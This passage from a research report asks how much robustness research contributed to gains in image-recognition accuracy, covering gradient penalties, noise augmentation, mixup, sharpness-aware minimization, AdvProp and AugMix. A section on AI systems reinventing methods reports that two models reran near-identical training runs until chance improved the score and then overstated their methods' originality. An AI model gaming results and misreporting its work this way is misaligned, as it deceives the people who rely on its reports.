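Robustness researchers knew some of this history. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, call penalizing the input gradient "a very old idea" and credit the 1992 version of Drucker and Le Cun's work. Their training objective is the ordinary loss plus λ‖∇ₓL‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They used the penalty for a different purpose, to train networks that resist attack and whose gradients help people understand the networks' decisions. An earlier paper on another defence had mentioned double backpropagation as a possibility, but as far as Ross and Doshi-Velez knew, nobody had analysed how well it worked.

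They tested the gradient penalty on three sets of small images of digits and letters. The penalized networks held up well against adversarial examples designed to fool other networks. Adversarial training sometimes did slightly better against these attacks when they were no stronger than those used in training, but the gradient penalty generally did better against stronger ones. Combining the two worked best in one set of tests. Accuracy on ordinary images usually did not change significantly. This revival therefore improved robustness but produced no clear capability gain to credit to anyone.

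Research on corrupted images revived the method of adding Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, to training images. Robustness researchers wanted networks that could cope with blur, snow, fog and camera noise, and they shared a benchmark called ImageNet-C, a set of test images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. In *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) cite a 1997 paper for the noise method. They found that it made networks more robust but usually less accurate on clean images. Clean accuracy fell from 96.2% to 94.1% on CIFAR-10, and from 76.4% to 75.6% on ImageNet with ResNet-50, a standard network.

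This seems to contradict the 1990s studies, in which noise improved generalization. The amount of data probably explains part of the difference. The handwriting experiment in *Tangent Prop* used at most 320 training digits, few enough for a network to memorize easily. Modern image collections are far larger, and standard training already includes cropped and flipped copies, so noise has less overfitting to prevent. Lopes and colleagues also found a drawback when they measured which patterns their networks responded to. Networks trained with noise all over the image had learned to ignore fine detail, including detail that helps to identify objects.

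The proposed remedy, Patch Gaussian, adds noise only inside a randomly placed square. It is a compromise between ordinary Gaussian noise and Cutout, a mainstream augmentation method that blanks out a square to improve clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian scored 96.6%, 0.4 points better than the baseline but no better than Cutout, which scored 96.8% or 97.0% depending on the size of the square. On ImageNet, it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.4 points and made almost no difference to a larger network. The clearest gain was in locating objects in photographs, where it raised a standard score from 33.2 to 34.2, while noise over the whole image reduced the score to 29.3.

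These figures may understate how much the method can improve clean accuracy, because the team chose the most robust settings that kept clean accuracy above a minimum. But based on these figures, anyone who already had Cutout would have gained no CIFAR-10 accuracy from the new method. The object-detection result is more likely to be a real spillover, but that test didn't include Cutout.

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) returned to adding noise over the whole image in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. Earlier attempts to use such noise against corruption had produced mixed results, and one team that trained on much heavier noise had found no benefit on kinds of corruption absent from training. Rusak and colleagues tuned the amount of noise, left half of the images in each batch clean, and started from a pretrained network. With these changes,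 plain noise beat almost all earlier defences on ImageNet-C for ResNet-50. They then improved robustness further by training the classifier against an adversary, a small second network that learns which kind of noise most confuses the classifier.

The basic technique, training with noise, was almost thirty years old, and its success depended on choices that the original idea didn't specify. Bishop's theory relates the regularization penalty to the size of the noise, but an engineer can't use it to work out how much noise will help ResNet-50 recognize a stop sign in snow.

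### What an earlier version can prove

Mainstream researchers published input noise, distorted copies and penalties on the input gradient as ways to improve generalization. Robustness research didn't originate these techniques, so its counterfactual contribution to the basic ideas is zero. Several people worked out the theory of input noise within a few years of each other, and *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance* extended the analysis to noise in the weights.

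However, a technique improves accuracy only when people use it, and published ideas can go unused for a long time. Simard and colleagues complained in 2003 that convolutional networks had existed for years without becoming popular among engineers, and blamed the difficulty of programming them. Neural networks in general had gone out of fashion. In 2000, the organizers of a leading conference on the subject reported that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. A forecaster who read the field's literature in 2000 could have identified most of the techniques that later mattered but been badly wrong about when they would matter.

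Sometimes researchers drop a technique for good reason. By 2003, Patrice Simard, the first author of *Tangent Prop*, was recommending a method that didn't use tangent propagation. He and his co-authors suggested that some specialized methods may have arisen only because computers used to be slow. With faster machines, training on distorted copies was good enough, so reviving tangent propagation might have improved accuracy very little.

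Mainstream researchers also revived some old techniques themselves. They returned to distorted handwriting in 2003 and to corrupted inputs in 2008. Ross and Doshi-Velez mention that another team was already using a related gradient penalty in 2017 to stabilize the training of image generators. In each case, the old technique helped solve a practical problem that didn't involve an attacker.

This suggests that mainstream researchers would probably have returned to an old technique if it clearly raised clean accuracy. If the technique lowered clean accuracy, as noise over the whole image did for ResNet-50, only people who cared about robustness had much reason to persist with it, and their work on it produced no capability gain. The difficult cases are techniques that seem harmful until somebody improves them. Patch Gaussian is a modest example, because a researcher interested only in clean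 accuracy would have had little reason to start from a method that lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by two points.

Selection bias is also a problem, because people look for a technique's precursors after it has succeeded, usually find some, and seldom count the old ideas that looked just as promising but that nobody revived. A fairer test would be to take the methods in a 1990s textbook, such as the one by Reed and Marks, and record how many of them mainstream researchers revived, and after how long. A precursor from 1992 would be strong evidence that the gain was coming anyway if researchers revived most of these methods within a few years of having enough data and computing power, but weak evidence if they revived one in ten.

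The argument that generalization research already had these techniques is weakest for strong adversarial perturbations. Double backpropagation penalizes the first-order effect of a small attack, but it doesn't search for a larger change that defeats the network. Training on adversarial examples has sometimes raised clean accuracy, as with AdvProp, and the existence of the older penalty doesn't show that it would have produced the same gain. Testing this would require training the same large network with each method and comparing the results on ordinary photographs.

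## Techniques that several groups found at about the same time

Simultaneous discovery is better evidence than an old paper of when a technique would have come into use anyway, because an old paper can show that the idea existed but not that anyone was about to use it. If a second group posts the same technique a month after the first, without having seen the first group's work, then the first group sped up its arrival by only about a month.

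### Why a second discoverer matters

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor. Robert Merton, another sociologist, collected 264 cases and went further in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", which implies that a discovery made only once needs explaining. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other people made them again. Merton (1963) added that lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all repeatedly pointed out the pattern, so the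 observation is itself something of a multiple discovery.

Examples don't show how common such cases are. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to count them, which have found low rates. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said they had been beaten to a result at least once, but their answers imply a risk of only about 2.5% for any one project. For US patents, even generous assumptions give a rate of 0.02%.

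The best data come from structural biology, where teams work out the shapes of proteins. Journals require them to upload each finished structure to a shared databank, which keeps it hidden until publication. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these records to find 1,611 races in which two or more teams had finished the same structure without seeing each other's results. These races involved 5% of all projects. We hardly have to guess what would have happened without the winner, because the losing team had already finished the structure and would have published it.

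Hill and Stein also looked at teams that were scooped after starting experiments but before finishing. These teams tended to add more structures to their papers and to write more about what the protein does. In a field without such a databank, it would be hard to tell that they had been close to the same discovery, so published duplicates probably understate how many people were on the way to a result.

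We can estimate the delay before a rediscovery from the rate of rediscovery. If other groups have a probability p of making a discovery in any given year, the chance that nobody makes it within t years is (1 − p)ᵗ. New Things Under the Sun uses 2% to 3% for p and finds a 54% to 67% chance that an abandoned idea stays undiscovered for 20 years. If p is 10%, that chance falls to 12%. The average wait is about 40 years if p is 2.5% and ten years if p is 10%. These figures assume that p stays constant, which is doubtful in a field that has grown as fast as machine learning.

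The higher figure is probably closer for important ideas, because more people look for them. Proteins that several teams solved independently received 26 citations over five years, against 17 for the others. Hill and Stein, in *Race to the Bottom*, expect the projects with the most scientific potential to attract the most competitors. But people can only compete for an idea if they can tell in advance that it matters. New Things Under the Sun concludes that the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards.

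Adversarial training could have been one of those, because it usually lowers clean accuracy. There is also historical evidence that a separate community can find things its neighbours miss for a long time. During the First World War, citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the research topics of scientists on the two sides grew less similar each year. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years, until the Cold War ended and he learned that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on similar problems.

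Still, a second discovery soon after the first is strong evidence that the technique was "in the air". Suppose we start out thinking a technique is equally likely to be in the air, meaning that another group has a 50% chance of finding it each year, or obscure, meaning that the chance is 2.5%. Another group would find it within three months 16% of the time if it was in the air and 0.6% of the time if it was obscure. If another group does find it that quickly, the probability that it was in the air rises from 50% to 96%.

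### Covering part of the image

In mid-August 2017, two groups posted nearly the same augmentation method within days of each other. Terrance DeVries and Graham Taylor's method, Cutout, blanks out a random square of the image. Random Erasing, by Zhun Zhong and colleagues, fills a rectangle of random size and shape with random pixel values and leaves some images untouched. Either method might hide the word "STOP" in one photograph of a stop sign and the edge of the octagon in another, so the network has to learn to use both.

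Both groups wanted to reduce overfitting and improve accuracy. They also mentioned robustness, which for Random Erasing meant recognizing partly hidden objects. Neither method involved an attacker. Even if we count one of the two papers as robustness research, its counterfactual contribution is close to zero, because the other would have given the field almost the same technique in the same week.

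The two papers appeared only days apart, so neither group could have copied the other. Both could build on dropout and denoising autoencoders, and covering a whole patch of the image was a small step from those methods.

### Blending pairs of images

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, trained networks on blends of two training examples. They posted the method in October 2017, and it takes two lines to state:

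x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are two images drawn at random from the training data, yᵢ and yⱼ are their labels written as lists of probabilities, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.7 and the images show a stop sign and a speed-limit sign, the network receives a mixture of the two and is trained to output "70% stop sign, 30% speed limit". The setting α controls how strongly the images are blended. When α is close to zero, nearly every blend is almost entirely one image, and the method is effectively ordinary training. The purpose is to make the network's output change steadily as one image fades into another.

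In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues offer mixup as a way to alleviate two faults of large networks: memorizing the training data and sensitivity to adversarial examples. Two of the four authors, Moustapha Cisse and Yann Dauphin, had published a defence against adversarial examples earlier the same year.

Mixup did more for accuracy than for security. It reduced error on clean images from 5.6% to 4.2% for a small standard network on CIFAR-10, and from 23.6% to 22.1% for ResNet-50 on ImageNet with long training. Under the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, it reduced a larger ImageNet network's error from 90.7% to 75.2%, but under a ten-step version of the attack, error fell only from 99.9% to 99.6%. Mixup helped more when the ten-step attack was computed on a different network, reducing error from 57.3% to 40.9%.

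About five weeks after mixup was posted, Yuji Tokozume, Yoshitaka Ushiku and Tatsuya Harada posted two papers on between-class learning, one on sounds and the other on images. To make recognition more accurate, they blended two examples from different classes in random proportions and trained the network to output the proportions. The paper on sounds appeared at the same conference as mixup. The conference's submission deadline was in late October, so the team must have done most of its work before mixup was public.

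Hiroshi Inoue posted SamplePairing in January 2018. He also wanted to improve accuracy, especially when labelled images are scarce. The method averages two images pixel by pixel but keeps only the first image's label.

Between-class learning and mixup are close to identical. When α is 1, the setting Zhang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, every value of λ is equally likely, much as in between-class learning. SamplePairing also blends images but doesn't blend their labels, and mixup lost nearly all of its gain on CIFAR-10 without blended labels. Zhang and colleagues measured an error of 5.18% with ordinary training, 4.24% with mixup, and 5.17% when they blended the images but gave each blend the label of whichever original contributed more. Inoue did get gains from SamplePairing, with a schedule that switches the blending off at intervals. Under a strict definition of "the same technique",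 however, two groups found mixup rather than three.

If between-class learning would have brought the same 1.4-point gain on CIFAR-10 five weeks later, mixup's counterfactual contribution was roughly 0.13 point-years. At most part of this is due to the robustness motive, because the researchers behind mixup also wanted better generalization.

### Perturbing the weights

The third group of papers concerns changes to a network's weights. We can picture training as a walk across a landscape where each position is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss. Two settings can have the same low loss on the training images, even if one is in a narrow ravine and the other in a broad valley. In the 1990s, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that networks in broad valleys, or flat minima, generalize better. New images shift the landscape slightly, which raises the loss much more in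 a ravine than in a valley.

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020), posted in April, brought this idea into adversarial training to address severe overfitting. After long adversarial training, one network correctly classified 84% of attacked training images but only 43% of attacked test images. In ordinary training, the gap between training and test accuracy is under ten points. The team found that networks with smaller gaps were in flatter regions of the loss landscape, and that several known improvements to adversarial training had been flattening it unintentionally. They then did this deliberately by choosing the most harmful change to the weights as well as to the images.

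Six months later, in early October 2020, *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret, Kleiner and colleagues) used worst-case changes to the weights to raise clean accuracy. It reported the best results up to then on several standard datasets.

The two objectives follow, without the second's ordinary penalty on large weights. As before, θ is the weights and J is the loss. The change to the weights is v, and the change to image xᵢ is δᵢ.

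Adversarial weight perturbation:

min over θ of [ max over v of (1/n) Σᵢ max over δᵢ of J(θ + v, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

with ‖vₗ‖ ≤ γ‖θₗ‖ for each layer l, and ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Sharpness-aware minimization:

min over θ of [ max over v of (1/n) Σᵢ J(θ + v, xᵢ, yᵢ) ]

with ‖v‖ ≤ ρ

If we set ε to zero, there is no attack on the images, so every δᵢ is zero and the innermost "max" disappears. The first objective is then the same as the second, except for the limit on v.

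Adversarial weight perturbation limits each layer's change in proportion to the length of its weights, while sharpness-aware minimization sets one fixed limit for the whole network. Suppose a network has two layers, with weights of length 10 and 1. With γ = 0.01, adversarial weight perturbation can change the first layer by up to 0.1 and the second by up to 0.01. With ρ = 0.1, sharpness-aware minimization could apply its entire change to the second layer, changing it by a tenth of its length. In many networks, we can multiply one layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10 without changing the network's answers. A fixed limit can make the same network look flat in one version and sharp in the other, whereas a relative limit adjusts to the size of each layer.

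The training steps are also nearly the same. Both methods move the weights a short way in a direction that raises the loss and compute the gradient there. They then return to the original weights and use that gradient to take a descent step.

*Regularizing Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Perturbation* (2020) appeared about a week after sharpness-aware minimization and also aimed to improve generalization. Its algorithm changes the weights in one or more uphill steps and shrinks the change whenever it exceeds a fixed length. If the algorithm takes only one step and reaches that limit, the update is the same as in sharpness-aware minimization.

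| | Adversarial weight perturbation | Sharpness-aware minimization | Adversarial model perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First posted | April 2020 | Early October 2020 | About a week later |
| Stated aim | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy |
| Attack on the images | Yes | No | No |
| Limit on the change to the weights | Proportional to each layer's weights | One fixed limit | One fixed limit |
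| Uphill steps | One by default | One | One or more |

The April paper aimed to improve accuracy under attack. The gain in clean accuracy came with the two October papers, either of which would probably have been enough alone. Robustness research gets credit for that gain only if the October teams needed something from it. They could get the preference for flat regions from research on generalization, as the April paper did. It is less clear where they got the idea of searching for the worst change to the weights. The April paper describes random changes as the common choice until then. Searching for the worst case and training on it is the basic recipe of adversarial training, which by 2020 was six years old and very well known. But mathematicians had studied worst-case optimization long before there were attacks on neural networks, so the idea could have come from their work instead.

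### Whether the groups were independent

A second discovery is evidence that the first wasn't needed only if the second group didn't rely on the first. Reference lists are weak evidence of whether it did. Zhang and colleagues cited Random Erasing, Goodfellow and colleagues' work on adversarial examples, and Drucker and Le Cun's double backpropagation, but not Cutout. In their abstract, Foret and colleagues credited "prior work connecting the geometry of the loss landscape and generalization" and didn't mention attacks. But six months is plenty of time to read a paper, and researchers can pick up an idea from a talk or a colleague without citing anyone. They also cite papers they found only after finishing their own work.

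In at least one case, robustness results clearly prompted a method aimed at ordinary accuracy. *Regularizing deep networks using efficient layerwise adversarial training* (2017) builds on the early papers on adversarial examples, which had shown that adversarial training can also reduce overfitting. Its method perturbs the network's internal values to improve performance on ordinary test data, and the paper presents this as a stronger alternative to dropout. If another group had read the same papers and published the same method that month, the simultaneous discovery would still have depended entirely on robustness research.

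Whether near-simultaneous discovery counts against crediting robustness research depends on where the groups' shared background came from. Cutout and Random Erasing both grew out of mainstream work such as dropout, so their near-simultaneous arrival is good evidence that the field would have found the technique without robustness research. Blending is a similar case, since between-class learning came from work on sound recognition. The evidence is weakest for the weight methods. If all three teams took the idea of training against the worst case from adversarial training, their agreement shows only that the next step was obvious to people who already knew about it.

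Even a small chance of a common prompt changes the result a lot. Suppose we add to the earlier calculation a 10% chance, whether or not the technique was in the air, that something in the robustness literature prompts a second group during those three months. The probability that the technique was in the air then rises to only about 70%, instead of 96%.

Conference deadlines also make discoveries look closer together than they were, because groups that would have finished at different times in the autumn all finish and post in late October. This matters little for estimating a delay in years, but it makes the five weeks between mixup and between-class learning only a rough measure of the time between the two discoveries.

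Selection bias affects clusters as well as precursors. People notice only the clusters that succeeded, but this does little harm because the argument over credit is about successful techniques. A worse problem is that the three clusters here were chosen because each technique had more than one discoverer, so they can't show how many successful techniques had only one. Finding out would require listing every technique that raised clean accuracy over some period and searching for rival discoverers of each. Hill and Stein could do this for proteins because every protein has a single shape to discover and the databank records who found it. In machine learning, people would have to judge case by case whether two methods are the same, and methods that look alike can differ in the part that matters, as SamplePairing shows.

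### Asking an AI system to reinvent a method

We could also test whether others would have found a technique anyway by hiding it from a capable researcher and seeing whether they find it. This is hard with human experts, who can't forget mixup once they have read about it, but an AI system trained before a paper came out has never seen that paper.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of this kind by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each and no internet access. Each had to develop a new training method that beat a strong existing one. Neither had seen the paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method developed by humans in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch used SDPO's improvement over the existing method as the standard for judging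 the models' results.

Sol's method achieved 35% of that improvement on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Epoch adjusted for the slowdown and excluded gains that were outside the rules, which left 15%. That remainder seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and then described their methods as more original than they were.

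Earlier models' failure to reinvent SDPO may reflect poor execution as much as a lack of ideas, so it doesn't show that the method was hard to think of. Newer models also fell short of the human result, even though their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several disappointing experiments.

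Other tests found a different weakness. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of a *Nature* news story, reports on work by Sayash Kapoor's team at Princeton. The team gave an AI system the research questions of two conference papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each. The system ran hundreds of experiments without getting stuck on technical errors, but the papers' authors graded its results 2 out of 6 for one question and 1 out of 6 for the other. It tended to settle on a hypothesis too early and didn't go back when its approach failed. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), in which AI agents try to rediscover the main finding of a published study, also found that most failures came from planning and drawing conclusions, and few from writing or running code.

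Agents do better when they have a clear number to improve. The AI company Prime Intellect had them edit a training program so that a model reached a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. The changes that worked included keeping the learning rate high for longer and averaging the weights near the end of training, both refinements of familiar tools. The same kind of search might have found Random Erasing and mixup, because each takes only a few lines of code and gives an easily measured gain. This is a guess, and it can't be tested with current models because their training data already includes both methods.

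A better test of how much credit robustness research deserves would use two AI systems trained only on text from before 2017, one with the papers on adversarial examples and one without them. Researchers could ask each system many times to improve clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and compare how often each came up with something as good as mixup or sharpness-aware minimization. This would isolate the effect of the robustness papers, which nobody can do with real history. The main obstacle is that a system trained on so little text might be too weak to find anything.

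If the system without the robustness papers found sharpness-aware minimization, that would show that the method could be derived from the mainstream literature, but not that researchers would have looked for it. The test gives the system a goal and a budget, whereas human researchers choose their own problems and compete for computers. Failure would be even harder to interpret, given how the models that already had information about SDPO performed.

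Repeated runs of one system are also a poor substitute for separate laboratories. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated research ideas based on their own papers. Models that answer without reasoning first produced a narrow set of similar ideas. Reasoning models covered a wider range, but none of them spontaneously suggested that an expected effect might not exist, which human scientists do more often. If 90 out of 100 runs reinvented mixup, they might all reflect the same tendency in the system, so we couldn't count them as 90 independent discoveries.

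## Gains that may have needed robustness research, and their rivals

If robustness research contributed to capability gains, it most likely did so through training methods that use attacks, or tools built to resist them, to make models better at ordinary tasks. The credit each method deserves depends on how far it beat the best alternative of its time.

### AdvProp

By 2019, adversarial training had a reputation for reducing clean accuracy, by roughly 10 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on ImageNet. It had improved clean accuracy only on small datasets such as MNIST, or with many unlabelled images. In November of that year, *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* reported a gain on ImageNet from labelled images alone. The method, AdvProp, came from a team at Google and Johns Hopkins University that wasn't trying to defend models against attacks.

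The team worked mainly with EfficientNets, a family of networks ranging from the small B0 to the large B7. The medium-sized B3 reached 81.7% accuracy with ordinary training but 78.2% when trained only on adversarial images. Training on adversarial images first and clean ones afterwards brought B3 back up to 81.5% and raised B7 from 84.5% to 84.8%, so the large network had apparently learned something useful from the adversarial images. The team suspected that the two kinds of image interfered with each other during training, and attributed this to batch normalization.

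A batch normalization layer rescales a network's internal values so that each averages zero across the current batch of images. Suppose one of these values averages 2 on clean photographs of stop signs and 4 on attacked ones. If a batch contains equal numbers of each, the layer subtracts the overall average of 3, which matches neither group. The clean photographs then average −1 and the attacked ones 1, although each group would have averaged 0 if normalized separately.

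AdvProp gives each kind of image its own normalization layers. At each step it computes attacks on a batch of clean images, sends the clean batch through the main layers and the attacked batch through an auxiliary set, and adds the two losses:

min over θ of [ J(θ, x, y) + max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The network uses all its other weights for both kinds of image. Engineers discard the auxiliary layers after training, so they don't make the finished network larger.

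AdvProp raised B7's ImageNet accuracy from 84.5% to 85.2% and the larger B8's from 84.8% to 85.5%, which was then the best result without extra data. Networks smaller than B4 gained at most 0.4 points, and those larger than B4 gained at least 0.6.

The separate layers mattered very little for B7. It reached 85.1% when the team used the older form of adversarial training, which sends both kinds of image through the same layers. Earlier teams had probably seen only losses because they used weaker networks and let the attacker change each pixel four times as much. The separate layers mattered much more on four networks from the older ResNet family, where the older form of training lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points and AdvProp raised it by 0.4 to 0.8.

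Using separate normalization layers doesn't depend on attacks. When the team also gave separate layers to images altered by an ordinary augmentation method, B0's accuracy rose from 77.6% to 77.9%, although B7's didn't change. A mainstream researcher could have found this trick. It is less clear why one would have tried training on attacked images, an idea that came straight from robustness research. But the paper lacks an obvious control, random noise with its own normalization layers, so we can't be sure that the extra images had to be adversarial.

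### AdvProp's rivals

Several teams trained B7 on ImageNet, so it is a good network for comparing methods. *AutoAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2018) used a search algorithm to find the combination of rotations, shears and other simple operations that gave the highest accuracy. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) replaced the search with random choices and two settings for how many operations to apply to each image and how strongly.

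| Training method for B7 | ImageNet accuracy | Extra images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard preprocessing | 84.0% | None |
| AutoAugment | 84.4% to 84.5% | None |
| AdvProp | 84.9% | None |
| RandAugment | 85.0% | None |
| AdvProp with AutoAugment | 85.2% | None |
| Noisy Student with RandAugment | 86.4% | 81 million, unlabelled |

The AdvProp paper compares B7 trained with neither AutoAugment nor AdvProp, with each alone, and with both. AutoAugment added 0.5 points, AdvProp 0.9, and the two together 1.2, so someone already using AutoAugment would have gained 0.7 points from AdvProp.

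But RandAugment had come out two months before AdvProp and had already taken B7 to 85.0%, only 0.2 points below AdvProp's result. Neither paper tested the two methods together. AdvProp contributed 0.2 points if people had to choose between the methods, or 0.7 if it would have added as much to RandAugment as it did to AutoAugment. The true figure is probably in between. Larger networks needed stronger distortions from RandAugment and also gained more from AdvProp, so the two methods may partly be reducing the same overfitting.

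AdvProp also needed far more computing power. A five-step attack takes five gradient computations, and the network then trains on both versions of the image, so each training step takes about seven times as much computation as an ordinary one. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) cut the original method to 15 passes through the data to match the computing budget of ordinary training, and the method's performance dropped severely. A laboratory could have used the extra computing power to train a larger network instead. EfficientNet-L2, with 480 million weights, reached 85.5% without attacks or extra data, and AdvProp reached the same score with B8, which has 88 million weights. AdvProp still had an advantage after training, because the smaller network takes much less computation to run.

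The last row of the table comes from Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, which was posted in the same month as AdvProp. They first trained a "teacher" network on labelled images and used it to predict labels for a huge number of unlabelled ones. They then trained a "student" network, at least as large as the teacher, on both sets, using RandAugment to distort the images and dropout to add further noise. The student became the teacher for the next round. L2 reached 88.4% after three rounds, according to the paper's revised version.

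That is 2.9 points above AdvProp's best result, but the two methods had unequal resources. Noisy Student used a Google collection of 300 million images, and its largest network trained for six days on 2,048 processor cores. AdvProp used only ImageNet's roughly 1.2 million labelled images. In a smaller, fairer comparison, Noisy Student used 1.3 million unlabelled images and simple augmentation to raise B5 from 83.3% to 83.9%. AdvProp, with standard preprocessing and no extra images, raised it from 83.2% to 84.0%. So the two methods gave about the same gain when Noisy Student had far fewer extra images. Noise was essential to the student's gain, because without it the student scored 83.2%, no better than its teacher.

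Noisy Student also made networks more robust, which surprised the team because it hadn't aimed for this. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that are difficult for networks to classify, L2 scored 83.7%, compared with a previous best of 61.0% and 44.7% for AdvProp's B7. But under a ten-step adversarial attack, accuracy rose only from 1.1% to 4.4%. Work on accuracy had therefore made networks much more robust to difficult natural images but barely more robust to attacks, which are what adversarial training is meant to defend against.

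AdvProp is still the clearest case of a gain in image recognition that needed robustness research, since it trains on adversarial examples. But it added a fraction of a percentage point of accuracy, mostly for large networks, and people with enough unlabelled images had a better option from the start.

### AugMix

AdvProp used a tool from robustness research to try to improve accuracy. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019), posted a month later, used tools from accuracy research and aimed to make networks robust to corruptions absent from their training data, such as snow or motion blur.

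AugMix makes three copies of a photograph and puts each through a random chain of one to three operations from AutoAugment's list. One copy might be rotated, another shifted, and the third sheared and reduced to fewer colours. AugMix then blends the copies in random proportions and blends the result with the original. A single long chain of operations can make a photograph unrecognizable, but blending adds variety while keeping the image fairly close to the original.

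The method makes two such blends of each photograph and penalizes the network if its predictions for them differ from each other or from its prediction for the original. If p is the prediction for the original, p₁ and p₂ are the predictions for the blends, and m is the average of all three, the training objective is

J + λ · ⅓ [ KL(p‖m) + KL(p₁‖m) + KL(p₂‖m) ]

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the network has to choose between "stop sign" and "speed limit", and gives "stop sign" a probability of 90% for the original, 90% for one blend and 60% for the other. The average is 80%, and the penalty before multiplying by λ is about 0.06. If all three predictions were the same, the penalty would be zero even if they were all wrong, but the ordinary loss J penalizes wrong predictions.

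On clean ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 had an error rate of 23.9% with standard training, 22.8% with AutoAugment and 22.4% with AugMix. But the AugMix team had removed some of AutoAugment's operations because they resembled the corruptions in the robustness test. With its full set of operations, AutoAugment matched AugMix's 22.4% error on ResNet-50, as did RandAugment, although the training set-ups weren't identical. On CIFAR-10, the average error across four networks was 5.4% with standard training, 5.0% with the reduced AutoAugment and 5.1% with AugMix. AugMix's gain of 0.3 points here is far below the 5 or more it showed in the later comparison with weak plain models.

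AugMix did much better on corrupted images. Average error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 29.0% with standard training, 26.0% with the reduced AutoAugment and 12.5% with AugMix. On ImageNet-C, where scores are relative to an older network's errors and lower is better, standard training scored 80.6, AutoAugment 72.7 and AugMix 68.4.

Some of this advantage was specific to the test. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, pointed out that an augmentation can resemble a test corruption without being the same operation. For instance, overlaying several shifted copies of a photograph looks much like motion blur. They built 30 new corruptions and kept the 10 least like those in ImageNet-C. On these, AugMix's lead over AutoAugment shrank from 5.8 points to 3.3. Patch Gaussian, Lopes and colleagues' method of adding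 noise inside a square, beat standard training by 8.8 points on the old corruptions but by only 1.1 on the new ones.

AugMix thus worked as intended, but it added almost nothing to the clean accuracy already available from AutoAugment or RandAugment. Much of its robustness also came from mainstream work. For one network, random chains of AutoAugment's operations alone reduced error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 26.9% to 17.0%. Adding blending and the consistency penalty reduced it to 11.2%.

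*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) had already reported that AutoAugment made networks more robust to corrupted images, though its inventors had tuned it only for accuracy on clean ones. A network trained with AutoAugment classified 86% of corrupted CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 83% for training with Gaussian noise and 81% for adversarial training. It was also the most accurate of the three on clean images. Training with noise or adversarial examples made networks rely less on fine detail, and they did better on noisy images but worse on images with fog or low contrast. Yet a network given only detail nearly invisible to people could still classify more than half of ImageNet correctly.

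### The same people on both sides

The author lists show overlap between robustness researchers and mainstream researchers, whom this report has so far treated as two groups. Ekin Cubuk and Barret Zoph, lead authors on AutoAugment and RandAugment, also co-wrote AugMix, and Cubuk co-wrote Patch Gaussian and the Fourier study. Jonathon Shlens was one of three authors on the 2014 paper that explained adversarial examples, and he co-wrote RandAugment five years later. Quoc Le co-wrote AutoAugment, RandAugment, AdvProp and Noisy Student. The Noisy Student team thanked Cihang Xie, first author on AdvProp, and Dan Hendrycks, first author on AugMix, for help with testing robustness.

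Most of these people worked at Google, so an idea could pass from one project to another without being cited. This weakens any argument that RandAugment was an independent mainstream discovery, since one of its authors had worked on adversarial examples for years. It also weakens the argument that RandAugment needed robustness research, because Cubuk and Zoph would still have had AutoAugment if nobody at Google had cared about robustness. They would probably have spent the time they gave to AugMix on some other way of augmenting images.

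What the robustness motive added to these people's work is therefore a more informative question than what would have happened without one of the groups. The motive led to the attacks that AdvProp used. It also supplied a reason to work on corrupted images in AugMix, which mostly improved robustness.

### What each method adds to an ordinary network

B7 was unusually large for its time. ResNet-50 was much more widely used, and the same papers report how each method affected its clean accuracy on ImageNet.

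| Method | Main aim | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix | Robustness | +1.5 points |
| AutoAugment | Accuracy | +1.3 |
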